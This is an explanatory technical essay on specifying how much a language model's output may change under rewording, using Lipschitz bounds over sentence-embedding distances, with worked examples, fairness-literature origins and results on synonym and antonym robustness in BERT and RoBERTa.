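# Lipschitz bounds on language model behaviour using sentence embedding distances

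## From a paraphrase relation to a distance between sentences

A Lipschitz bound on a language model's behaviour limits how much the model's answer may change when someone rewords the question. A second neural network, the sentence encoder, turns each wording into a list of numbers, and the model's output may change by at most a constant times the distance between the two lists. A simpler requirement, that a model give the same answer to any two questions with the same meaning, is hard to define precisely.

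Take a question that somebody might put to a chatbot, in five wordings:

- Can I take ibuprofen if I have high blood pressure?
- Is it OK to take ibuprofen when you have high blood pressure?
- Is ibuprofen safe for people with high blood pressure?
- Are painkillers safe for people with high blood pressure?
- Are painkillers safe for people with heart disease?

The two wordings at the top are clearly paraphrases. Most readers would also accept replacing "you" with "people", and many would accept "painkillers" for "ibuprofen" in casual conversation. But a doctor could well answer the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure differently from the one about painkillers and heart disease, because the second question also covers other drugs and illnesses.

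### Why a yes-or-no relation is hard to specify

A paraphrase relation is a yes-or-no judgement that two sentences mean the same. Given such a relation, we can require the model's outputs f(x) and f(x') to be identical whenever x and x' are paraphrases, but we must first decide which pairs are. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as two units of language that carry the same meaning, then lists pairs that are hard to classify. "We met at the club" matches "We met at the nightclub" only if the club was a nightclub. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" mean much the same when the speaker owns one dog, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may still love dogs. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question but is used as a request. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) found no universally accepted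 definition, and the ones it collected range from "the same meaning" through "a similar meaning" to sentences that merely appear in similar contexts.

Annotators have this difficulty too. *PARADE* (2020), a dataset of paraphrases from computer science, had annotators grade each pair on four levels from "not equivalent" to "completely equivalent", then split the scale in the middle to get a yes or a no. Although the annotators had training in the subject, their average agreement with the majority verdict was a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Guidelines often ask for less than exact equivalence. Those in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) asked annotators whether two sentences have "approximately the same meaning".

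That "approximately" causes a logical problem as well as a practical one. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) gives a short proof that if "equivalent" means "true exactly when the other is true", then the relation is transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Approximate sameness is not transitive because small shifts add up, as they do down the list of ibuprofen questions. The ancient paradox of the heap has the same structure, since removing one grain never visibly stops a heap from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. If a model must answer each question in such a list the same way as the next, it must also answer the first and last the same way, even though their right answers may differ. Dividing the list into separate groups avoids this, but then two nearly identical questions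 fall on opposite sides of a division, and the requirement doesn't limit how differently the model answers them.

*Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2020) treats paraphrase as transitive and applies this to Quora Question Pairs, a set of about 404,000 pairs of user questions with human labels. Following chains of paraphrases produced more than 114,000 new paraphrase pairs, along with 90 pairs that were joined by a chain but that annotators had marked as different. The paper treats these 90 as labelling errors and changes their labels to paraphrase. Some surely are errors, such as "What is the color of the sun?" and "What is the colour of the Sun?". But the 90 also include "When do people usually get married?" with "Why do people get married?", and "Can skipping increase my height?" with "How can you increase your height?". The annotators look right about those two,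 and the chains may have failed because of one mislabelled pair or several small shifts in meaning.

Ninety conflicts in 404,000 pairs is few, but it is a lower bound, because the method detects a conflict only when an annotator has labelled the inferred pair. Training on the extended and corrected data raised a classifier's accuracy on the original test questions from 90.35% to 90.96%, so most of the inferred pairs were probably correct. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) extended its data in the same way but warned that transitivity is a strong assumption, especially for noisy text.

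When language models reword text repeatedly, it often drifts from the source, but not always. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts along chains of translations and found that small changes in phrasing and fact accumulated into a steady drift. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some chains of rephrasing kept drifting while others fell into short cycles. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), similarity to the original dropped at first, then stayed about level for most models. A specification still has to cover every chain that somebody could write, including one built to drift.

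Graded invariance avoids having to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. It limits how much outputs may differ in proportion to how much the inputs differ in meaning, so it needs a number for each pair of sentences. Wahle also wants future systems to reflect that human judgements are graded. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) uses the term "semantic continuity" for the property such a number would need, that small edits of meaning produce small shifts in embedding space and large edits produce large ones.

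### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder is a neural network that maps a sentence x to a vector e(x), its sentence embedding, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Modern sentence encoders go back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, the Google language model it builds on, judged similarity by reading two sentences together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences required about 50 million runs of the network and took about 65 hours. Reimers and Gurevych retrained BERT to read each sentence alone and to place sentences with similar meanings near each other. The same search then took about five seconds, because the network ran only once per sentence and the rest was arithmetic on vectors.

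The training needs examples of pairs and no definition of meaning. In contrastive training, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes it, each example comes with a positive, a text that belongs near it, and with negatives, texts that belong far away; the training pulls the positives closer and pushes the negatives off. For negatives, developers mostly borrow the positives of the other examples in the same batch, which costs nothing extra. The usual loss function, InfoNCE, is

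loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ],

where s₊ is the similarity score of the positive, the sum runs over the positive and all negatives, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a recent encoder, uses τ = 0.02. At that setting a negative whose score lies 0.1 below the positive's carries only 1/148 of its weight in the sum, so the training soon stops caring about easy negatives. Developers therefore also look for "hard" ones that resemble the right answer, which according to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) force the model to learn finer distinctions.

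Two features of this recipe affect how well the resulting encoder measures distance. First, the loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 0.3 to every score in the batch leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't determine what a similarity of 0.8 means, and encoders can crowd even unrelated sentences into a few directions (anisotropy). Second, in training for search, the positive is a relevant passage, which need not be a paraphrase. A sentence and its negation are relevant to much the same queries, and encoders tend to put them close together (negation blindness).

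*Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) compared the embeddings of 78 short texts with those of a paraphrase and of a text of similar length about something else. The original was closer to its paraphrase in 77 cases. This was an easy test because the other text had a completely different meaning, whereas a Lipschitz bound has to rely on the encoder for much finer differences.

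### Comparing two vectors

The standard score for two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them: 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives something that looks like a distance, and many people use it as one. It lacks a property that distances ought to have. Under the triangle inequality, going from A to C directly is never longer than going by way of B. Put three vectors of length 1 at 0, 45 and 90 degrees:

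| Measure | 0° to 45° | 45° to 90° | Sum of the two steps | 0° to 90° directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Angle | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° |
| Euclidean distance | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1.41 |

With 1 − cosine, the distance between two vectors can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third, which violates the triangle inequality. The angle and the Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between the tips of the vectors) satisfy this inequality for any three vectors, which makes them metrics.

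The distance 1 − cosine fails the triangle inequality because, for vectors of length 1, it is half of a squared Euclidean distance. *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) derives the identity ‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − x·y). Squared distances fail the triangle inequality even on a line. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the example of the points 0, 1 and 2, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Taking the square root of 1 − cosine gives a distance that satisfies the inequality. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) gives a more general rule for functions of the angle that are zero at zero. Such a function violates the inequality if it is convex near zero, and satisfies it if it is increasing and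 concave up to 180 degrees. The function 1 − cosine is convex near zero, while the Euclidean distance, which equals twice the sine of half the angle, is concave throughout.

Below, "embedding distance" means the Euclidean distance between two sentences' embeddings, each scaled to length 1. It equals √(2(1 − cosine similarity)) and ranges from 0 to 2.

If the distance between sentences is a metric, the triangle inequality guarantees that the two ends of a chain of near-paraphrases are no further apart than the sum of the steps. With cosine distance (1 − cosine), which is not a metric, they can be considerably further apart. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cosine distance and gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the range for paraphrasing. Two steps of 0.2 can produce a distance of 0.72, where a metric would allow at most 0.4, because each step is an angle of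 about 37 degrees and the two together can make 74 degrees.

Some researchers avoid embeddings altogether. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant assumes numerical inputs and so does not directly apply to text. It recommends the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. This distance is a true metric and needs no trained network, but it is a poor guide to meaning. Two of Wahle's examples, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", say the same thing but share no words, whereas deleting "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning. An edit distance therefore puts the paraphrases far apart and the opposites close together. Sentence embeddings handle the paraphrases much better, but how they handle the opposites has to be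 tested.

### Measuring a change in output

The bound also needs an output distance, and the choice depends on what the model outputs. For a single label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", the natural distance is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ. The bound then reduces to a yes-or-no relation, because the labels must be equal when L times the embedding distance is below 1 and are unconstrained otherwise. A proposition in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) states that, for a classifier with deterministic labels, a Lipschitz bound is equivalent to robustness under some yes-or-no similarity relation. An embedding distance therefore gives a graded bound only if the output is also graded.

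Total variation measures the distance between two probability distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, runs from 0 to 1, and is a metric. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. It is neither symmetric nor limited to 1, but it suits the next-word probabilities that language models compute. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves that the divergence between the next-word distributions after two contexts is at most 2L times the distance between the context embeddings, plus 4ε, which is a Lipschitz-type bound. The proof assumes that the word scores of the process generating the text are already Lipschitz with constant L, up to a slack of ε, so it leaves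 open whether any particular model meets this condition.

Free-text answers are harder to compare. Suppose a model always replies "Ask your doctor first" to one wording of the ibuprofen question and "Check with your doctor first" to the other. Over exact strings, the total variation between the two answer distributions is 1, the maximum, though the advice is the same. We can instead sample many answers, group those that mean the same, and compare the probabilities of the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups answers in this way. It describes its test of equivalence as slightly "soft", so the groups are not strictly well defined, though inspection of the outputs usually showed clear-cut cases. Grouping therefore requires a paraphrase relation between outputs too, though the answers are at least often short.

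Another remedy maps each answer to a point in a space and measures distances there. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) does this for tasks such as placing a text on an ideological scale. It excludes arithmetic, formal logic and program code, because changing one + to a − barely alters the text but drastically changes the result.

### The bound

With an output distance D, an embedding distance d and a constant L, the Lipschitz bound on a model f reads

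D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ L · d(e(x), e(x')) for all inputs x and x'.

The encoder e is a separate network from the model f and is used only to measure the distance between sentences. A higher L makes the bound looser, as *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) notes for the same kind of constraint.

Suppose, for illustration, that "Can I take ibuprofen if I have high blood pressure?" and "Is it OK to take ibuprofen when you have high blood pressure?" have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Their embedding distance is then √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32, so with L = 0.5 the total variation between the two answer distributions can be at most 0.16. Suppose the model answers the first wording with "yes" 20% of the time, "no" 30% and "ask a doctor" 50%, and the second with 30%, 25% and 45%. The total variation is half of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10, which satisfies the bound. If the second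 wording instead got 45%, 20% and 35%, the total variation would be 0.25, which violates the bound at L = 0.5 but satisfies it at L = 1, where the limit is 0.32.

Suppose the "Can I" wording and "Are painkillers safe for people with heart disease?" have a cosine similarity of 0.68. The distance between them is then 0.8, and with L = 0.5 the answers may differ by up to 0.4. The model can therefore give a different mix of answers to a different question, which it could not do if answers had to be identical along a chain of paraphrases. The bound also limits the total change along the chain. If each of the four steps down the list measures 0.32, the two ends are at most 1.28 apart and their outputs differ by at most 0.64.

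### Where the form comes from

The inequality comes from work on discrimination. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes that similar individuals should be treated similarly, in cases such as a credit card company using tracking data to decide which cards to show visitors to its website. A classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y. Here d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, and D measures the distance between their distributions. D can be total variation or, more strictly, the largest logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same outcome. With the stricter choice, the definition includes differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee for releasing statistics about a database,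 as a special case.

Several observations by Dwork and colleagues apply unchanged to language models. A classifier that treats everyone alike always satisfies the bound, so the bound alone does not measure quality, and they minimise a loss function subject to it. If the distribution over full answers satisfies the bound in total variation, so does the distribution of anything computed from those answers, such as a label or summary. Their definition also does not need the triangle inequality. A footnote requires only that d be symmetric, nonnegative, and zero between a person and himself. The bound could therefore use 1 − cosine and lose only the control over chains.

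The analogy fits less well for the metric. Dwork and colleagues meant d to measure how similar people truly are for a particular task or, failing that, to be the best approximation society had agreed on, open to public discussion and perhaps imposed by a regulator. They called justifying the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Sentence encoders are readily available, and anyone can download one and compute the distance between any two sentences. But those distances come from contrastive training on whatever pairs the developers collected, and no one has debated them. The same encoder is also used for a question about drug doses and a request for a poem, although which differences matter depends on the task.

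About a decade after the definition was proposed for people, *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation* (2020) applied it to systems that complete sentences. Under this version, prompts that are similar by some metric should yield similar distributions over outputs. *SenSeI* (2020) called the metric the crux of the definition and suggested basing it on word or sentence embeddings for language. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) puts the condition in a language model's instructions, asking it to treat similar pairs of question and answer option alike.

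Kawamoto (2019), in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, expressed the definition in a formal logic of statistical knowledge. His version is D(μ_v ‖ μ_v') ≤ ε · r(v, v'), where μ_v is the distribution of outputs on input v, r is a metric on inputs, and ε plays the role of L. In the logic, this means roughly that the closer two inputs are, the harder it is for an observer who sees only the outputs to tell them apart. The logic makes the claim more precise, but Kawamoto states that his work provides no method for checking or guaranteeing the property.

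### Why it takes two runs to break the bound

A Lipschitz bound limits the difference between a language model's answers to two inputs, so no single answer can refute it. By contrast, one approved application is enough to refute the requirement that a person with no income be denied a loan, an example from *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022). Computer scientists call a requirement like the Lipschitz bound a 2-safety property. A counterexample to it is a pair of runs, as *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains for neural networks. The standard way to check such a property is self-composition, which treats two copies of the program, run side by side, as one larger program, so that a single run of the larger program can violate the requirement. Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2019) work on making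 this efficient for conventional software in *Property Directed Self Composition*, and *CertiFair* (2022) builds the doubled network to check individual fairness. Doubling makes the object of the proof twice as large and the space of inputs vastly larger, since every sentence can be paired with every other. Testing is also harder when a model samples its answers. The bound then compares distributions, so a tester has to draw many answers to each wording to show that a pair of wordings violates it.

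## Theory: what the bound demands and what follows from it

Finding no violation across many pairs of wordings shows a tester that the model is steady, but not that its answers are good. A chatbot that replies "Ask your doctor" to every question, even a request for a poem, satisfies the Lipschitz bound for every L, including L = 0, because its output never changes. Similarly, if we swap "yes" and "no" in all the answers of a model that satisfies the bound, the distances between outputs stay the same, so the new model also satisfies the bound but is wrong wherever the old one was right.

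A developer can lower the Lipschitz constant L of any model by making it less useful. Suppose the model gives a fixed refusal half of the time, regardless of the question, and otherwise answers as before. The refusals cancel when we subtract one output distribution from another, so the total variation distance between any two output distributions halves, and so does L. In general, giving a fixed reply with probability α multiplies L by 1 − α. A low constant is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

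Dwork and colleagues combine the two in a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program chooses the output distributions for all individuals at once, which works when everyone can be listed. With only a sample, they remark, one must also extend the classifier to everybody else, and a chatbot's developer always has to do this.

### Any test set yields some constant

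On a finite set of texts with distinct embeddings, every model satisfies the bound for some L. It is enough to set L to the largest ratio of output distance to embedding distance over all pairs of texts. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) make this observation about datasets of people in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*. If two texts have the same embedding but different outputs, no L is large enough. For example, an encoder that reads only the first few hundred words of a document gives the same embedding to two documents that differ only after that point, so the bound fails if the model's outputs for them differ.

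The claim that a model "satisfies a Lipschitz bound" on a test set is uninformative without a value for L. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound restricts the model's outputs on a pair of texts only if their embedding distance is below 1/L. The table shows how quickly this range shrinks as L grows.

| L | Restricts pairs closer than | In cosine similarity, above | Largest output change allowed at cosine similarity 0.95 |
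|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.98 | any |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.995 | any |

The largest ratio is an unstable statistic because it depends on one extreme pair. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues therefore report the 0.99 quantile, the value that 99% of the ratios do not exceed. A set of 1,000 texts has 499,500 pairs, so this measure ignores about 5,000 of them. It is sensible for comparing the fairness of several classifiers, but it is much weaker as a test of whether a language model treats rewordings alike, because the ignored pairs are the ones where a small difference in wording made a large difference to the output.

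Adding texts to the test set can raise the largest ratio but never lower it, so a measured constant is only a lower limit on the true one. Some constant exists for the set of all questions up to a given length, because that set is finite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 pieces, which is too many to find the largest ratio by checking every pair.

### The least constant that a pair forces

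We can also start from the right answers and ask which constants they permit. If the correct outputs for two texts differ by D, and the texts lie at embedding distance d, then any model that gives the correct outputs needs

L ≥ D / d.

A single pair is enough to force this.

The questions "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" differ in one word, but the usual answer is yes to the first and no to the second, because warfarin is a blood thinner and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding. If the encoder gives them a cosine similarity of 0.98, their embedding distance is 0.2. A model that always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second has a total variation of 1 between them, so it needs L of at least 5. At L = 5, the bound restricts only pairs closer than 0.2. The two wordings of the blood pressure question from the previous section are 0.32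 apart, so the bound allows the model to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

One pair with opposite answers at distance d therefore makes the bound vacuous for all pairs at least that far apart, whatever they are about. The L required for the warfarin question also applies to requests for poems. If the right outputs differ by less than 1, the bound becomes vacuous at a slightly larger distance. For example, a model that should say "yes" 90% of the time to one question and 10% of the time to another at distance 0.2 needs L ≥ 4, which makes the bound vacuous from 0.25 onwards.

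A developer could instead insist on a low L and accept mistakes on the pair. The cost is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that the model answers the first question correctly and q' the same for the second, where the right answers differ. The first question's right answer is wrong for the second question, so it has probability at most 1 − q' there. The total variation is then at least q − (1 − q'), and the bound gives

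q + q' ≤ 1 + L · d.

At a distance of 0.2, average accuracy on the two questions is at most 55% with L = 0.5, 60% with L = 1, and 70% with L = 2. Maximizing accuracy under the bound is the smallest case of the linear program of Dwork and colleagues, with two individuals and two outcomes.

The inequality L ≥ D/d also places a requirement on the encoder. Let L* be the largest ratio D/d, over all pairs of texts, for a model that always gives the right outputs. The bound can usefully constrain outputs on paraphrases only if most paraphrases are closer than 1/L*. If an encoder places some reversal, a small edit such as "withhold" to "administer" that reverses the meaning, closer than it places ordinary paraphrases, then no value of L both permits the right answers and usefully constrains the outputs on those paraphrases. An encoder that is good on average can still fail this way, because the closest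 reversal sets L*.

### Why yes-or-no outputs turn the bound back into a relation

The problem gets worse if the model outputs a single label. The bound then reduces to a yes-or-no relation, where two texts are similar if L · d < 1 and similar texts must receive the same label.

*Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* proves that a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz bound if and only if it gives the same label to every pair the relation counts as similar. If the classifier gives x and x' the same label, the output distance is 0, so the pair meets both requirements. If the labels differ, the output distance is 1 and the bound becomes 1 ≤ L · d, which holds exactly when the relation does not count the pair as similar. The bound therefore requires labels to agree whenever the distance d is below 1/L.

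A threshold brings back the paradox of the heap, because "has the same label" is a transitive relation and "closer than 1/L" is not. Suppose a classifier labels each of the five ibuprofen questions "safe" or "unsafe", and each of the four steps down the list measures 0.32, as in the earlier illustration. With L = 3 the threshold is 0.33, so each question must get the same label as the next, and all five must share one label. The first and last questions must therefore match, even though they are further apart than 0.33 and the bound would allow them different labels if they were the only two questions.

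More generally, if a line joins every two texts closer than 1/L, any two texts connected by a path of lines must have the same label. If the texts that people might write are packed densely enough, one connected group could include nearly all of them, and the classifier would have to be nearly constant. A larger L breaks up the group but allows more paraphrases to get different labels. For a deterministic classifier, then, the only advantage of an embedding distance over a paraphrase relation is that the threshold is explicit.

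Graded outputs avoid this. A model might give "safe" a probability of 0.75 on the first question and 0.68, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.30 on the others. The probability changes by at most 0.13 per step and by 0.45 from the first question to the last. With L = 0.6, the bound allows a change of 0.19 per step, and 0.48 overall if the first and last questions are 0.8 apart. The answer changes gradually as the question does, which is what graded invariance was meant to permit.

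But many applications show the user only the most probable answer, which is a deterministic label, so the collapse applies. In this example, the label changes from "safe" to "unsafe" between the third question and the fourth. The graded bound would also hold for a label computed from one sampled answer, but it does not hold for the most probable answer, because that depends on the whole distribution.

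A weaker guarantee survives where the model is confident. If the most probable answer leads the runner-up by a margin m, then moving to a text at distance d lowers the leader by at most L · d and raises the runner-up by at most L · d. The leader stays ahead as long as

d < m / (2L).

For the first ibuprofen question, the margin is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so with L = 0.6 the top answer is guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of 0.42. For the third question, the margin is 0.10 and the guaranteed distance is 0.08.

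### Bounds within a radius and bounds with slack

The bound as written applies to all pairs, however unrelated. That can be too strict at long range, since it seems odd to give up accuracy on one question because of another on a different subject. For example, a question about tax and a question about fish might be at distance 1 and have opposite answers. With L = 0.5, the model's average accuracy on the two could be at most 75%.

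The obvious remedy is to apply the bound only to pairs within some radius r. A developer could require L = 0.5 within a distance of 0.35, so that close rewordings change the output by at most 0.175, and leave all other pairs unconstrained. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe a related 2021 proposal by Petersen and colleagues, which requires only that a model be locally Lipschitz, meaning that every input has a neighbourhood in which the bound holds. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues present this as a compromise, because the full condition can be unwieldy and lead to very restrictive training problems. For texts, though, the neighbourhood needs a stated size, because in a finite set of texts with distinct embeddings, each text has a neighbourhood so small that it contains no other text, and every model then meets the local condition.

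Restricting the radius does not help when two close texts require opposite outputs. The warfarin pair, at distance 0.2, is inside a radius of 0.35 and still forces L ≥ 5. The restricted bound can also constrain distant pairs. If a chain of texts connects two distant texts and no step exceeds the radius, their outputs differ by at most L times the total length of the chain. In ordinary space this would restore the original bound, because a straight line can always be cut into short steps. But most points between two sentence embeddings do not correspond to any sentence, so there may be no chain of texts along the straight line.

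Another variant adds slack:

D(f(x), f(x')) ≤ L · d(e(x), e(x')) + ε.

The slack ε allows for noise from estimating output distributions with a limited number of samples, and for small differences between texts that share an embedding. With it, a pair requires only L ≥ (D − ε)/d. Slack helps little with reversals, because fitting the warfarin pair at L = 1 would require ε = 0.8, which would also allow the outputs for two nearly identical wordings to differ by 0.8. Chaining the bound over four steps gives a total slack of up to 4ε, but applying it directly to the two ends gives only ε.

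### From word scores to probabilities

*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* uses a bound with slack. It is a useful example because its proof follows the last step a language model actually performs. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

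The paper defines an (L, ε)-Lipschitz-logit process as one where the score of word w after a context c is g_w(f_c) plus an error of at most ε. Here f_c is a vector that represents the context, and each function g_w changes by at most L times the distance between two such vectors. The theorem mentioned in the previous section then reads, for the next-word distributions P and P' after two contexts c and c':

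KL(P ‖ P') ≤ 2L · ‖f_c − f_c'‖ + 4ε.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Going from c to c', each score changes by at most δ = L · ‖f_c − f_c'‖ + 2ε. The distance contributes the first term, and each of the two contexts has an error of up to ε.
2. Each exponential changes by a factor of at most e^δ, so their sum does too.
3. The logarithm of a word's probability is its score minus the logarithm of the sum. Each part changes by at most δ, so the log-probability changes by at most 2δ.
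4. The divergence is an average of such changes, so it is also at most 2δ.

Step 3 already gives a stronger result than the theorem, because the limit of 2δ on the log-ratio holds for every word, not only on average. The largest log-ratio is the stricter output distance of Dwork and colleagues. They also show that total variation is at most 1 − e^(−d), where d is that distance, so here it is at most 1 − e^(−2δ).

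Total variation can also be bounded more directly, without using the divergence. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax changes probabilities by at most half as much as the scores change, when the same norm measures both changes, and that 1/2 is the smallest constant for which this holds. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had reported 1/4. To bound total variation, we can treat any set of words A as one outcome and all other words as another. Each outcome's combined score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its words' scores. If every word's score changes by at most δ, so does each combined score. Softmax on the two combined scores gives the probability of A, which therefore changes by at most δ/2. Since this holds for every set A, the total variation is at most δ/2.

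With δ = 0.2, the divergence bound limits total variation to 0.45 (by Pinsker's inequality, the standard conversion), the log-ratio bound limits it to 0.33, and the softmax result limits it to 0.10. A looser derivation can therefore make a good model appear to have no useful guarantee.

Nair's result also covers temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Dividing the scores by a temperature T raises the softmax constant from 1/2 to 1/(2T). The constant is 5 at T = 0.1 and grows without limit as T approaches 0, where the model always picks the top-scoring word. This is the same collapse that occurs with deterministic labels, derived here from the scores.

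What the theorem assumes is easy to miss. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the score of a word is the inner product of f_c with that word's own vector. The condition then holds exactly, with ε = 0 and L equal to the length of the longest word vector. So the theorem applies to real models, but f_c is the model's own internal vector at its last layer, whereas the Lipschitz bound on behaviour uses a separate sentence encoder. To connect the two, someone would have to show that

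‖f_c − f_c'‖ ≤ K · d(e(x), e(x'))

for some constant K, and the total variation would then be at most L · K · d / 2. The theorem gives no K. A corollary does give a constant relative to the word vectors of the two contexts, for transformers with bounded inputs among others. But that distance compares the first word with the first word, the second with the second, and so on, so it needs contexts of equal length and measures changes of wording rather than of meaning.

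The theorem also covers only one next word. The total variation over a whole answer is at most the sum of the limits for each word, so a limit of 0.01 per word adds up to 1 after 100 words.

The paper's experiments use bigram models, which predict a word from the single word before it. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, the researchers mixed each word's next-word statistics with those of the 50 nearest words in embedding space. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from about 700 to 520 for a crude model and from about 310 to 295 for a stronger one. So words with nearby embeddings have similar continuations on average. This is weak evidence about whole questions, where one word can reverse the answer.

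### When the distance is wrong

So far, a bad distance has led to a large L. If a developer instead fixes L and trains the model to satisfy the bound, a bad distance leads to wrong answers. Researchers encountered this problem in image classifiers several years before it came up for text.

Most work on adversarial examples, inputs built to make a model fail, had looked at tiny changes to an image that alter the model's answer but that a person can't see. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied the reverse failure, where the content of the image changes and the answer doesn't. The researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. Some numbers in its final layer decide the class, and the decision ignores the rest. They combined the deciding numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network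 in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the model gave them exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. A standard network that cannot run backwards failed in the same way when they searched for such images by optimisation.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it ignore changes that alter the true label. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. If a distance is misaligned at some input x, the nearest input with a different label, at distance r, is closer to x than some other input with the same label as x. A classifier forced to keep its answer for x only within a radius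 smaller than r may still get the farther input wrong, which is too much sensitivity. If it labels x correctly and must keep that answer beyond r, it will get the nearer input wrong, which is too much invariance. No radius rules out both errors. For a deterministic classifier the radius is 1/L, so the argument applies to the Lipschitz bound.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test images under any change of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit, trying to turn each digit into another. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The classifier matched the human labels on only 12% of the 50. The proof was mathematically correct and the model kept its answers, but the permitted changes were large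 enough to change the digit.

Ordinary test accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test set contains tidy, centred digits and none of these in-between cases. A language model benchmark with paraphrases but few close reversals would have the same gap, and a model that ignored the decisive word would score well on consistency.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, extended the experiment to text. They trained BERT and its relative RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and to keep their answers when words are replaced by synonyms. They then attacked the models in two ways. One attack swapped in synonyms to make the answer change. The other swapped one word for its antonym, which should change the answer, to see whether the model kept its original answer.

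| Model and training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds | Accuracy on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 37% | 57% | 84.0% |
| BERT, trained on synonyms | 11% | 63% | 83.8% |
| BERT, trained on synonyms and antonyms | 26% | 34% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa, normal | 31% | 56% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on synonyms | 10% | 67% | 86.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained on synonyms and antonyms | 28% | 33% | 87.4% |

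Training on synonyms made the models better at ignoring harmless changes but worse at noticing important ones, and it barely changed accuracy on normal data. The tradeoff is smaller than for digits, where the certified model did no better than chance on the edited images. Most of the insensitivity to antonyms was there before the training. An antonym doesn't always change the right answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so in some of the successful attacks the model made no mistake.

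The rows with both kinds of training matter most for the Lipschitz bound. For these models, Chen and colleagues pulled a sentence and its synonym version together in the model's internal space and pushed the antonym version away. Both attacks succeeded less often than against the normally trained models, though the synonym attack worked more often than after training on synonyms alone. This agrees with the theory, in which the tradeoff comes from the distance and a better distance weakens it. The test antonyms came from the same kind of word list as the training antonyms, so the experiment doesn't show that the models learned to notice reversals of meaning in general.

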